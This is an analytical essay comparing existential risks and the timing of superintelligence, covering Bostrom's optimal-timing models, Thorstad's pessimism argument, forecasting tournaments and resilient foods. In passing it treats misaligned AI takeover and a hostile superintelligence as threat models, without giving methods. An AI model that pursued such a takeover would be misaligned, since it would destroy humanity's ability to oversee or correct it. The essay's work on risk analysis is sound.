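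In *Superintelligence*, eleven years later, Bostrom still thought superintelligence should come before advanced nanotechnology, because it could reduce the risk from nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would not reduce the risk from superintelligence. But he no longer drew the same conclusion about when superintelligence should arrive. He pointed out that arguments for haste depend on the assumption that superintelligence is equally risky whenever it arrives. He expected the risk to fall considerably over several decades as people worked on how to control it. A delay could then be worthwhile even though it left more time for other catastrophes.

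### State risks and step risks

Bostrom's book distinguishes two kinds of risk by how they depend on time. A state risk accumulates for as long as a situation lasts. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid, which is more likely to have hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029 if nobody deflects it. The risk from nuclear arsenals also accumulates each year they exist. A step risk comes from a single transition, and its size depends mainly on how people handle that transition. The arrival of superintelligence is perhaps the clearest example.

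People have a reason to leave a risky state as soon as they can, but no general reason to hurry a risky step, since delay may make the step safer or more dangerous. Superintelligence is a hard case because developing it might be a dangerous step that also takes people out of a risky state.

Suppose that AI carries a 20% existential risk if people build it now and a 10% risk if they spend ten years making it safer. Suppose also that aligned AI ends all background risk, the yearly existential risk from everything other than AI. These numbers are invented. Without waiting, humanity has an 80% chance of survival. If it waits, it has to get through ten years of background risk, b, and then through the arrival of AI, so its chance is

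(1 − b)¹⁰ × 0.9.

If the background risk is b a year, the first choice gives a survival chance of 0.9 × (1 − b)¹⁰, which is 89% when b is 0.1% and 74% when b is 2%. The second choice gives 80%, so the two are equally good when b is about 1.2%.

The wait could also be shorter or longer than ten years. If AI risk continues to halve every ten years, the best date for AI to arrive is when another year of safety work would raise the chance of surviving AI by the same proportion as another year of background risk would lower the chance of surviving until then. The economic analysis of this choice goes back to a 2021 model by Binder, which Bostrom (2026) summarizes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The table applies this timing rule to the example.

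| Background risk per year | Survival with no wait | Survival after ten years | Best wait | Survival with the best wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80% | 89% | 38 years | 95% |
| 0.5% | 80% | 86% | 16 years | 86% |
| 1% | 80% | 81% | 7 years | 82% |
| 2% | 80% | 74% | none | 80% |

A background risk of 1.2% a year is very high, since over a century it would add up to a 69% chance of existential catastrophe even without AI. Ord estimates the total risk this century, including AI, at one in six. Even if all of that risk came from other sources, the background risk would be only about 0.18% a year. Waiting ten years would then be worthwhile if it lowered AI risk from 20% to below 18.5%.

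Background risk could be higher than Ord believes, and it could rise as dangerous biotechnology becomes cheaper. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's guide to part of Bostrom's book, includes Kenzi Amodei's argument that Bostrom underestimated background risk relative to the risk from AI. The argument rests on the great filter, a hypothetical obstacle that keeps civilizations from spreading through space. A hostile superintelligence would probably spread through space visibly, so if the filter lies ahead of humanity, some other danger, perhaps one nobody has thought of, is more likely to strike first.

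Readers in the group's discussion replied that the obstacle may be in the past, for example if living cells almost never form. One of them added that the known dangers don't look nearly deadly enough to stop almost every civilization, which makes a past obstacle more likely. An AI might also destroy its makers without leaving their planet. The argument therefore gives a reason to be less sure that background risk is low, but no figure to compare with 1.2%.

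### If aligned AI does not make the world safe

The case for haste depends on aligned AI reducing the other dangers. If it did nothing about them, people would face the same background risk before and after it arrived, so their chance of surviving that risk over a long period, such as a century, would be the same whether or not they waited. Their overall chance of survival would be 80% of that figure without waiting and 90% of it with a ten-year wait. Waiting would therefore be better at every level of background risk, even 2% or 5% a year.

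If aligned AI halved background risk instead of ending it, the break-even point in the example would rise from 1.2% to about 2.3% a year. If aligned AI made the other dangers worse, perhaps by helping many people design pathogens, its early arrival would only lengthen the more dangerous period.

An AI system can follow its makers' wishes without making the world safe, because its makers may not control what everyone else does. A company with a well-behaved system could design a vaccine, but it could not force a rival power to give up its warheads. To end background risk, someone would need enough power to stop every other dangerous project, and that power could itself lead to a bad world order that lasts. People who want aligned AI early as a fallback therefore have to assume more than that the AI will be aligned.

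In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), McAleese argues that delaying advanced AI gives people more time to solve the alignment problem but exposes them for longer to other dangers, especially from synthetic biology and nanotechnology. McAleese concludes that a delay will tend to lower total existential risk if the risk from AI is high relative to the sum of the other risks, and to raise it if the risk from AI is relatively low.

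This is a useful rule of thumb, because a large risk leaves more room for improvement. But the decision also depends on how fast AI risk falls. If it stayed at 50% during a ten-year wait, a background risk of 0.1% a year would lower the chance of survival from 50% to 49.5%. McAleese also mentions war and a "hardware overhang" as complications. An overhang builds up if chips keep improving while people hold back AI development. When development resumes, someone could use the extra computing power all at once, and AI might advance too suddenly for people to respond, so a ten-year wait might not reduce the risk.

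In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wanted to postpone superintelligence until 2040. Its researchers think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it long enough to prepare. If AI risk starts at 20% and halves every ten years, as in the example, it would fall to about 7.6% after a 14-year delay. The delay would then be better than not waiting if background risk were below about 1% a year. This calculation does not address whether governments could enforce so long a delay.

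### Bostrom's case for haste

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom arrives at much shorter delays by asking what would be best for people alive now. He calls this a person-affecting perspective and leaves the interests of future generations for later work. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects that an aligned superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

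His simplest model offers a choice between building superintelligence immediately and never building it. People now have about 40 years left to live on average. If medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Building superintelligence with a probability x of killing everyone therefore raises average life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

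which is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be a third.

A second model allows people to wait. Everyone has a yearly risk of death of m₀, or 1/40, before superintelligence and m₁, or 1/1,400, after it. The chance that superintelligence kills everyone starts at p₀ and falls at a rate r because of safety research. (If the risk falls by a fraction g each year, r is −ln(1 − g).) Life expectancy is highest if people wait for

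t = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

years, or don't wait at all if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. When the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, for example, the best delay is eight months. Very slow progress usually favours an immediate launch, since waiting achieves little, and very fast progress needs only a short wait. The longest delays come from high initial risks that fall slowly.

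This is the same trade-off as in the earlier example, with ordinary death in place of background risk. A yearly death rate of 1/40 is 2.5%, about twice the break-even point of 1.2%. To see how much the best date depends on ordinary death, we can set m₀ to a background risk of 0.1% and m₁ to zero. The formula then gives the best date for humanity's survival instead of for individual lives. The last column in the table shows the results.

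| AI risk at the start | Yearly fall in AI risk | Best delay in Bostrom's model | Best delay with only a 0.1% background risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | none | 79 years |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 29 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 7 years |
| 50% | 1% | none | 170 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 38 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 8 years |

It isn't sound to plan 170 years ahead by assuming that these rates will stay constant. But the columns differ greatly throughout, and the difference comes entirely from whether individual deaths count. When someone dies of old age in 2030, that person loses the chance of a very long life, but humanity keeps its future because other people are still alive and more will be born.

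Bostrom mentions other existential risks as a reason to think that the world without superintelligence is not safe. But his basic model has no separate term for them, and a background risk of 0.1% would hardly change a death rate of 2.5%. His short delays are therefore weak evidence on whether aligned AI should arrive early to protect humanity from pathogens or nanotechnology. He also notes that his *Astronomical Waste* (2003) showed that, from the impersonal perspective, which includes future generations, even very long delays can be best if they lower existential risk.

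Some of the paper's later models give different delays. If people value benefits 3% less for each year they have to wait, centuries of extra life are less attractive, and they should be more careful. For a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best delay grows from none to 29 years. It returns to none if life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now, because impatient people then want to reach the better life sooner.

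In another model, Bostrom divides the wait into two parts. Before anyone has a system capable of becoming superintelligent, safety researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once the system exists, they can test it directly and use it to help with their work, so he expects safety research to advance rapidly at first and then slow down. Under many of his assumptions, the best policy is to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before fully deploying it.

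A late pause could also make sense for someone who cares only about humanity's survival. If researchers could cut the risk from 20% to 10% by working with the finished system for a year, waiting would improve the odds of survival unless the background risk during that year were above 11%. But that year might be unusually dangerous. Bostrom warns that systems just short of superintelligence could help people make weapons or push governments towards war, which would be a reason to keep the pause short.

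He also examined what would happen if medicine ended most ordinary deaths before superintelligence arrived. In the two-stage model, the best pauses became longer, but not dramatically. The increase was limited partly by the early burst of safety progress and partly by the 3% yearly discount, which gives people a reason to hurry even when few of them are dying. With a 1.5% discount, the pauses grew much longer in the cases where AI was still very risky. The results therefore depend on impatience as well as mortality, neither of which is an existential risk.

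### The critics and Bostrom's replies

The mathematician Olle Häggström found the paper alarming because Bostrom had done so much to make people care about existential risk. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that the paper counts only existing people and mostly measures how long and how well they live, ignoring much of what they want. He thinks few ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. He also thinks nobody should take such a gamble for everyone without the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, a subject Bostrom does not discuss.

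Häggström notes that in some cases the model favours an immediate launch even at a 95% risk of disaster. The basic model gives this result when safety research doesn't reduce the risk. If the risk starts at 95% and falls by just 0.1% a year, the best delay is about 17 years. The result is still a fair test of the premise that only the life expectancy of existing people matters, because anyone who rejects an immediate launch even when waiting would not reduce the risk must care about something else.

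Bostrom answered similar criticism in an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. One reader, whom a later comment identifies as Jan Kulveit, pointed out that ordinary people want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end. Bostrom agreed but said that concern for children favours a later date, concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one, and the wish for the world not to end belonged in the analysis of existential risk that he had set aside. He said he did not endorse the person-affecting perspective as the whole truth and had examined one part of ethics at a time because ethics is complicated.

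Another critic in the discussion argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that governments usually consider even fewer interests than his model includes, since they care little about foreigners or people in future millennia. The critic answered that governments plan centuries ahead for nuclear waste, and that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction. This answer is strong because, under the model, nothing would be lost if everyone alive lived happily and no more children were ever born.

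Häggström also suspects Bostrom of wanting to encourage haste with memorable phrases while keeping a disclaimer to fall back on if anyone objects. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and in the discussion he accepted that people might well quote the paper carelessly. The dangers of a pause that he lists, such as secret military projects or a temporary ban that becomes permanent, would matter from either perspective.

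The person-affecting case for speed could also weaken without any change in ethics. *Superintelligence 27* notes that if some other technology already gave existing people a reasonable chance of living far longer, they would have much more to lose from a catastrophe and should become cautious again.

### Advancing the safer technologies

People don't have to treat AI as a single technology that is either early or late. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, in *Differential Technology Development* (2022), propose influencing the relative timing of innovations in order to reduce a particular risk. Governments and funders would delay technologies that increase the risk and advance those that reduce it. The helpful technologies are of three kinds:

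- safety technologies, which make a dangerous technology less dangerous, such as software that stops a DNA synthesizer from making a known virus;
- defensive technologies, which protect people from the harm, such as vaccines and air filters;
- substitutes, which provide the same benefit with less risk, such as a way to study a disease without growing the live virus.

*Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) traces the term in its title to Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, sees a possible forerunner of the idea in the Mohists of ancient China, who taught besieged cities to defend themselves so that wars of aggression would become impractical.

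*Differential technological development*, an online introduction to the subject, raises the worry that efforts to influence which technologies arrive first are futile because people will eventually invent whatever is feasible. Even if that is true, the order matters. A vaccine that arrives five years before a virus can prevent a catastrophe that might kill everyone if the vaccine arrived five years after the virus.

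In the waiting example, this approach can do better than delay. If safety research halved AI risk from 20% to 10% by the date when AI would have arrived anyway, the chance of survival would be 90%, slightly above the 89% from waiting ten years at a background risk of 0.1% a year. Defences against other dangers also make waiting less dangerous. If better vaccines and air filters lowered background risk from 2% to 0.5% a year, the best wait in the earlier table would rise from zero to 16 years. Success against pathogens would therefore give people more time to align AI, even though it might not help them do so directly.

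The approach is hardest to apply to AI, because the same research can both reduce risk and add to it. A method that makes a system follow instructions more reliably is a safety technology, but it also makes the system more useful, which attracts funding for a more powerful successor.

### Could faster growth be safer?

The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner questioned in 2020 whether slower technological progress would make people safer. In his model of growth and existential risk, humanity is in a "time of perils", advanced enough to build weapons that could end civilization but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. As people become richer, each new possession adds less to their lives, but staying alive is worth as much as ever, so they spend a growing share of their income on safety. Faster growth may raise the risk in the near term, but it can also bring a safer period sooner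 and improve humanity's overall chances of survival.

In later work with Aschenbrenner, the economist Philip Trammell argued that if humanity is living through a time of perils, faster progress would probably lower total risk or leave it unchanged, as long as people choose good policies. State and step risks show why both results are possible. If the dangerous period lasts 50 years, with a state risk of 1% a year, the total risk is 39%. Doubling the speed of progress shortens the period to 25 years and lowers the total to 22%. If the danger comes from the inventions themselves, however, doubling the speed fits the same number of risky steps into half the time, so the yearly risk rises to about 2% and the total remains about 40%.

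Neither case includes most people's worry about speed, which is that they may handle each step worse with less time to prepare. If the yearly risk tripled to 3% when progress doubled, the total would rise to 53%. Tomasik warns in *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* that fast technological development may create extremely powerful tools, especially AI, before society has worked out how to use them. The growth models avoid the problem only if governments respond to danger about as quickly as it appears. That is doubtful for technologies whose harm falls mostly on other countries or future generations, since the people deciding how much to spend on safety would not bear most of the loss.

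These models are about the speed of progress in general. They may be right that a richer world is safer, but that is no reason to hurry AI in particular if medicine or clean energy could make people richer with less danger.

### Several technologies at once

All these arguments assume that the arrival dates of AI and the other technologies are at least partly independent. They may not be, because a superintelligence could develop the other technologies itself. In 2003, Bostrom expected the first superintelligence to quickly develop any technology that people could then foresee, including mature nanotechnology and weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power. *The Free World Must Prevail*, in *Situational Awareness*, likewise predicts that billions of automated researchers could make decades of military progress in a short time.

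In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI capable of speeding up research could produce a century of technological progress within a few years. People would then have to deal with new weapons of mass destruction, AI-assisted dictatorships and other serious problems in rapid succession. A plan to develop AI before nanotechnology might put only months between the two, so people may have no real choice about the order.

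This only slightly weakens Yudkowsky's argument if a single aligned superintelligence gets far ahead of everyone else, since the same system could invent the dangerous technologies and guard against them. The danger is greater if several companies and states have AI that can do research but cannot protect the world from the results. Engineered pathogens, new weapons and more powerful AI could all arrive within a few years of each other, before any of these companies or states had an aligned superintelligence. For this reason, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people should start preparing for some problems now instead of leaving them all to future AI systems.

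Institutions might not speed up along with research. Governments took 23 years after the first atomic bomb to agree on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. If a century of progress took ten years, 23 years' worth would take just over two years.

Using a technology also takes more than research. An AI system might design a virus and a vaccine on the same day, but a small laboratory could make the virus, while the vaccine would need trials, factories and people willing to take it. Unless governments had built the factories and planned the trials beforehand, faster research could unintentionally make the virus available before the vaccine.

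## Do these links make AI risk the first priority?

The case for putting AI risk first combines four arguments:

- AI is the most probable cause of an existential catastrophe.
- If AI goes wrong, humanity has no fallback.
- If AI goes well, it will reduce the other risks.
- A high risk from AI makes work on other dangers less valuable, because AI may destroy whatever that work saves.

All four could be true and still make a weaker case than they seem to, because they partly count the same thing.

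### Estimates for each cause

In *The Precipice*, Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next hundred years at 10%. He multiplied a 50% chance that human-level AI arrives in that time by a 20% chance that its arrival leads to such a catastrophe. His estimates for engineered pandemics and nuclear war were about 3% and 0.1%.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since collected estimates in a more organized way, through a tournament it held from June to October 2022. It reported the results the following year in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The 169 participants were specialists in the various risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. They forecast the chances, by 2100, of human extinction and of a catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. According to the Longterm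 Wiki, the specialists gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction, while the superforecasters gave 9% and 1%.

| Cause | Ord: existential catastrophe within 100 years | Superforecasters: catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 2.1% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3% | 0.8% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 4% |
| All causes | about 17% | 9% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear war was about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe. The AI specialists in the tournament put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 12%, almost six times the superforecasters' figure. The columns also measure different outcomes, since humanity might recover from a catastrophe that killed a tenth of all people.

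The tournament rewarded people for persuading one another, but few changed their minds. The participants who best predicted other people's forecasts tended to give lower estimates of risk. Their accurate predictions show that they understood the range of opinion, but not that they were right about AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the two groups on 38 shorter-range questions that resolved by mid-2025 and finds that they were about equally accurate overall. This removes one reason for trusting the superforecasters more, but predicting events three years ahead is a limited test of anyone's judgement about 2100.

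A newer survey, from May and June 2026, found more agreement about smaller disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that experts and superforecasters both think AI is more likely than not to cause a major harmful event by 2050. Such an event could be much less severe than a global catastrophe, so this forecast is not comparable to Ord's 10%.

AI poses the largest existential risk on Ord's figures, three times that of engineered pandemics and a hundred times that of nuclear war. Someone who shares the superforecasters' view of AI has much less reason to put it first based on the size of the risk alone.

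### What the lack of a fallback adds

The existential risk from a catastrophe is its probability multiplied by the probability that humanity never recovers from it. Shulman and Thornley note in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that a recovery counts even if it takes many millennia. This is why Ord could put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5% but the existential risk from nuclear war at only 0.1%.

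Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pandemic has a 10% chance of destroying civilization and the survivors have a 90% chance of recovering. The existential risk from the pandemic is 1%. Suppose also that an AI takeover has a 5% chance of happening and nobody recovers from it, so the existential risk is 5%. AI is then five times as large an existential risk, although the pandemic is twice as likely.

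The 5% estimate for AI already accounts for the lack of a fallback, which is why it is 5% instead of 0.5%. Giving AI ten times more weight because nobody could recover would count the same factor twice and make AI seem fifty times as important as the pandemic instead of five. This mistake is easy to make with published figures. Ord's estimates, for example, already allow for recovery from both AI and engineered pandemics, and they make AI about three times as large a risk.

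An estimate that leaves out the chance of recovery, such as the superforecasters' figures for catastrophe, has to be adjusted for it. If humanity has a 90% chance of recovering from a nuclear catastrophe and no chance of recovering from an AI catastrophe, their 4% for nuclear war becomes an existential risk of 0.4%, while their 2.1% for AI stays the same. AI then moves from second place to first. But some AI catastrophes would leave no hostile system behind. If half were like this, and humanity had the same 90% chance of recovering from them, the figure for AI would fall to about 1.2%.

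AI might also destroy the fallbacks for other dangers. If an AI takeover kills everyone, losing those fallbacks adds no further harm, because the estimate for AI risk already includes those deaths. Losing a vaccine factory, for example, matters separately only if people survive the AI disaster, remain free and then face a pandemic. The loss would then make the pandemic more likely to cause permanent harm.

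The absence of a fallback also limits what people can do about AI. They can reduce the existential risk from a pandemic by preventing it or by making recovery more likely. If better food stores and archives cut the chance of permanent collapse after a pandemic from 10% to 5%, they would halve the existential risk without preventing any outbreaks. After an AI takeover, they would do little good, because the hostile AI would still be there. The argument from fallbacks makes prevention the right kind of work on AI, but it doesn't show that another dollar spent on prevention will achieve more than a dollar spent on recovery from something else.

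### How soon aligned AI would help

Aligned AI might protect people against pathogens, nanotechnology and perhaps war. If it did, the value of other work on these risks would depend on how long humanity has to wait for aligned AI. Suppose the background risk is 0.1% a year and aligned AI ends that risk when it arrives.

| Years until aligned AI | Background risk during the wait |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% |
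| 25 | 2.5% |
| 50 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 9.5% |

Work on other dangers can prevent only the catastrophes that would otherwise happen before AI arrives. A programme that removed a fifth of this background risk would lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points if AI were ten years away and by about 1 point if it were fifty years away. If the risk from AI is 10%, safety researchers could achieve the same reductions by removing a fiftieth of that risk in the first case and about a tenth in the second.

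Slow projects lose the most value if superintelligence arrives soon. If it arrived in ten years, a refuge that took eight years to build would be useful for two, whereas a stock of protective masks could be ready in one year and useful for nine. A misaligned superintelligence would also make most other precautions useless, because they would fail rather than become unnecessary. Someone who expects superintelligence soon should therefore favour quick projects whether or not they expect it to be aligned.

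The effect is much weaker if aligned AI only halves the background risk. With aligned AI ten years away, the background risk over the century would then be about 5%, and work against pathogens would remain useful throughout. The years just before aligned AI may also be unusually dangerous. If the background risk were 0.5% a year during a ten-year wait, those ten years would carry as much risk as fifty years at 0.1%.

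### Thorstad's model

Under the product formula, a 10% risk from AI lowers the value of other work by a tenth, and a 90% risk lowers it by nine-tenths. This changes the ranking of the risks without making work on AI more valuable. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that a high risk can even make all work on existential risk less important. He disputes the combination of two common beliefs, that existential risk is high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable.

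He extends a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Each century that humanity survives has the same value, v. Each century also carries the same probability, r, of human extinction. The expected value of the future is then

v × (1 − r)/r.

The future is worth four centuries like this one if the risk is 20% per century, and 999 if it is 0.1%.

Now suppose that people halve the risk for this century only. If the risk starts at 20%, their chance of surviving the century rises by 10 percentage points. Surviving is worth 5v on average, counting this century and everything after it, so the gain is 0.5v. If the risk starts at 2%, their chance rises by only one percentage point, but surviving is worth 50v, so the gain is again 0.5v. With a higher risk, there is more danger to remove but a shorter expected future to save, and the two effects cancel exactly. In general, removing a fraction f of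 this century's risk is worth f × v, whatever the risk is.

If safety work removes a fixed number of percentage points of risk, it is worth less on pessimists' higher risk estimates. Removing one point is worth 0.5v when the risk is 2% but only 0.05v when it is 20%.

Thorstad then tries more generous assumptions. If each century is better than the last, so that the tenth is worth ten times the first, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 50v at a risk of 0.2%, but still only half of v at 20%. Even a policy that removed a tenth of the risk in every future century would be worth just five-ninths of v at the higher level. He does find one assumption that rescues the pessimist's case, which is that the danger is temporary. If humanity faces a risk r for N centuries and a much lower risk afterwards, removing a fraction f of this century's risk is worth

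f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × V,

where V is the expected value of the safe future. *High risk, low reward*, a later version of the paper, gives the values for removing a tenth of a 20% risk, in units of v:

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
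| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. The first is in danger for only a weekend, so it makes sense to spend a great deal on surviving it. The second is in danger for a year and will almost certainly die whatever they do, so they might as well enjoy the time they have.

Thorstad doubts that the period of danger will be short. Greater political unity might make people take existential risk more seriously, but a country with 5% of the world's population already has a twentieth of humanity's interest in survival, so unity could increase its concern at most twentyfold. Settling other planets would mainly reduce the existential risk from natural disasters, which Ord puts at only 1 in 10,000 per century. Thorstad also questions Aschenbrenner's model, in which richer societies buy more safety.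 In that model consumption causes the danger, whereas pessimists fear new technology. Technology for safety can be dangerous too, since a device that can push an asteroid away from the Earth might also push one towards it.

Aligned AI is the obvious candidate for ending the danger, perhaps because it would let one authority manage every other risk. Thorstad mentions this reply in a footnote but sets it aside because it depends on questions about AI that he could not settle in the paper. The reply could succeed in his model. If aligned AI ended the dangerous period within this century and left a risk of 0.1% per century, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth would be worth 20v.

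That requires a very safe world. A background risk of 0.1% per year adds up to 9.5% per century, and if aligned AI left that risk in place, the same work would be worth only about 0.2v. The reply therefore works only if AI nearly eliminates the other dangers in addition to following its makers' wishes.

The prospect of a safe future also supports work on risks other than AI. If a safe future lies ahead, humanity could lose it to a pandemic in 2030 as completely as to a misaligned superintelligence in 2040. Preventing either one saves the same future, so reducing existential risk from pandemics by one percentage point is worth about as much as reducing the risk from AI by one point. AI has a special claim to priority only if work on it also makes the safe future more likely in other ways, for example by producing systems that can restrain other dangerous projects without becoming tyrannical.

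### Should everyone who cares about the far future work on AI?

Longtermists consider improving humanity's long-term future a central moral concern, and some think most of the moral value at stake lies there. In their EA Forum essay *Longtermists Should Work on AI*, Campos and Ace argue that nearly all longtermists should work on AI if they want to do as much good as possible. Superintelligence could kill everyone or bring enormous benefits, and Campos, whose ideas the essay presents, thinks no other cause has such large possible gains and losses.

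Campos and Ace think work on AI would remain ahead of other causes even after its returns had fallen. This is their answer to the usual objection that people should spread their effort over several causes because nobody knows which is the most important. They say spreading effort makes sense when causes are comparable or when extra effort has diminishing returns. They also expect few people to be unsuited to AI work, since the field can use managers, writers, psychologists and people with political influence as well as programmers.

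One commenter agreed that AI would largely determine the future but thought the essay too dismissive of other existential risks. Someone with exceptional skill in nuclear policy might reduce total risk more by staying in that field. With Ord's figures and the product formula, nuclear work reduces total risk more than AI work if the person can remove a share of nuclear risk at least about 110 times as large as the share of AI risk they could remove, which few people could do. For engineered pandemics, the factor is only 3.6, and an experienced virologist with no background in AI might easily exceed it.

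Campos would not accept Ord's 3% for pandemics, because he thinks extinction from a disease in the next few decades is very unlikely. Genetic sequencing should soon reveal viruses that spread unnoticed, he argues, and around 1,000 survivors might be enough to repopulate the Earth. In the discussion, he challenged critics to describe, step by step, how a pandemic or nuclear war could lead to extinction, and to multiply the probabilities of the steps. Others objected that this method favours dangers with simple stories over those with complex ones, and that publishing a detailed plan for a deadly pandemic could help someone carry it out. Campos agreed that publication is dangerous, and noted that if ten people each have a 95% chance of keeping a secret, there is only a 60% chance that it stays secret.

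The argument about extinction also leaves out collapses from which people never recover. A commenter pointed out that even with a 90% chance of recovery, the existential risk from a collapse is a tenth of the collapse's probability, and that a factor of ten is small compared with the other uncertainties. Campos replied that a factor of ten still matters when many people put AI risk at 10% or more. He calculated that engineered pandemics would need more than a 5% chance of causing a collapse this century to overturn his claim that 95% of longtermists should work on AI. With a 90% chance of recovery, a 5% chance of collapse would mean an existential risk of 0.5%, a twentieth of the 10% for AI.

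Campos's calculation divides people roughly in proportion to the risks, which is inconsistent with his assumption that the first few thousand people all achieve equally much. Under that assumption, if everyone is equally good at both jobs, all of them should work on AI. A proportional division makes sense when returns diminish, so the 95% figure depends on the diminishing returns that Campos sets aside, as well as on his estimates of risk.

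Work on other dangers might also reduce the risk from AI. The commenter who defended nuclear work noted that a global catastrophe would affect whether, when and how people build AGI. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance of a great-power war before superintelligence arrives, and that war would raise the risk from AI from 10% to 15% because governments would rush their projects. Eliminating the chance of war would then lower AI risk by one percentage point. That equals the background risk over ten years in the earlier example, but a list of risks by cause would include all of it under AI. Keeping relations between the great powers stable may therefore be some of the most useful work on AI risk.

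### Resilient foods and AI safety

Diminishing returns could favour a neglected cause even if AI is the larger risk. Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022), in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, tested this by comparing AGI safety with preparations to feed people after a disaster. Resilient foods, which depend less on sunlight than ordinary crops, include seaweed, mushrooms grown on wood, sugar made from plant fibre, and protein from bacteria that live on natural gas. Engineers could convert existing factories to make some of these foods during a nuclear winter if they had worked out how beforehand.

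The researchers considered a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia and smaller shocks that cut world food production by about 10%. They estimated how likely each disaster is, how much of humanity's long-term potential it would destroy, how much of that loss preparation would prevent, how long the preparation would stay useful and what it would cost. Because these estimates are uncertain, they gave each a range and had a computer draw 32,000 combinations of values.

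They built two versions. Denkenberger chose the inputs for one of them, using a survey of researchers for the effects on humanity's future, and Sandberg chose the inputs for the other. The averages differ greatly in places:

| Input | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war, chance per year | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Potential lost in a nuclear war | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss preparation prevents | 30% | 20% |
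| Food shock of 10%, chance per year | 3% | 0.9% |
| Potential lost in a food shock | 13% | 0.03% |
| Years the preparation stays useful | 20 | 75 |
| Cost | $80 million | $40 million |

Both versions also allow for the possibility that a food plan would make leaders less afraid of nuclear war and willing to keep more weapons. The researchers judged this effect to be at most a few per cent of the benefit on average.

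For AGI safety, the study adapted an unpublished model from other researchers. Its averages imply an existential risk from AI of about 5%. In the model, about 500 people would be working on safety by the time dangerous systems arrived, and doubling the total work would prevent 3% of the bad outcomes. One more researcher costs about $6 million over a career but eventually brings others into the field. The study compares spending on resilient foods with spending on AGI safety beyond an expected $3 billion. When the study appeared, donors had pledged over $1 billion to AGI safety and funding was about $10 million a year, while resilient foods had received less than $1 million in total. The comparison assumes logarithmic returns, so an extra dollar achieves half as much once total spending has doubled.

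| Money for resilient foods | Chance that it does more good than AGI safety, survey version | The same, Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| The next dollar | 98% | 99% |
| The 100-millionth dollar | 84% | 93% |

On average, the next dollar for resilient foods was 400 times as valuable as a dollar for AGI safety in the survey version and 100 times as valuable in Sandberg's. For the 100-millionth dollar, the ratio fell to 6 in the survey version and to 3 or 4 in Sandberg's.

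These percentages describe uncertainty about the inputs, and Denkenberger and colleagues warn that uncertainty about the models is also very large. Only 8 of the 32 researchers they surveyed replied. Four of the eight had links to ALLFED, which promotes resilient foods, and two had co-written the study. The questions also assumed that nuclear war would reduce humanity's potential and that preparation would help.

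The survey version's estimates are hard to reconcile with each other. Its averages imply that humanity loses about 0.25% of its potential each year to nuclear war and another 0.4% to food shocks, which would add up to nearly half over a century. But in the AI part of the same model, total existential risk from every cause, including AI, is 16% over a hundred years. A loss of potential can include setbacks short of an existential catastrophe, but these would have to be enormous to explain the gap.

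Sandberg's version avoids this problem, with an expected loss from nuclear war of about 3.4% over a century, but that is still about 34 times Ord's 0.1%. With Ord's figures for nuclear war and AI, and everything else unchanged, the next dollar for resilient foods would do about one and a half times as much good as a dollar for AGI safety. The 100-millionth dollar would do less than a tenth as much. If superintelligence arrived in ten years and made the food preparations useless from then on, even the next dollar would probably do more good in AGI safety, because the preparations would have much less time to pay off.

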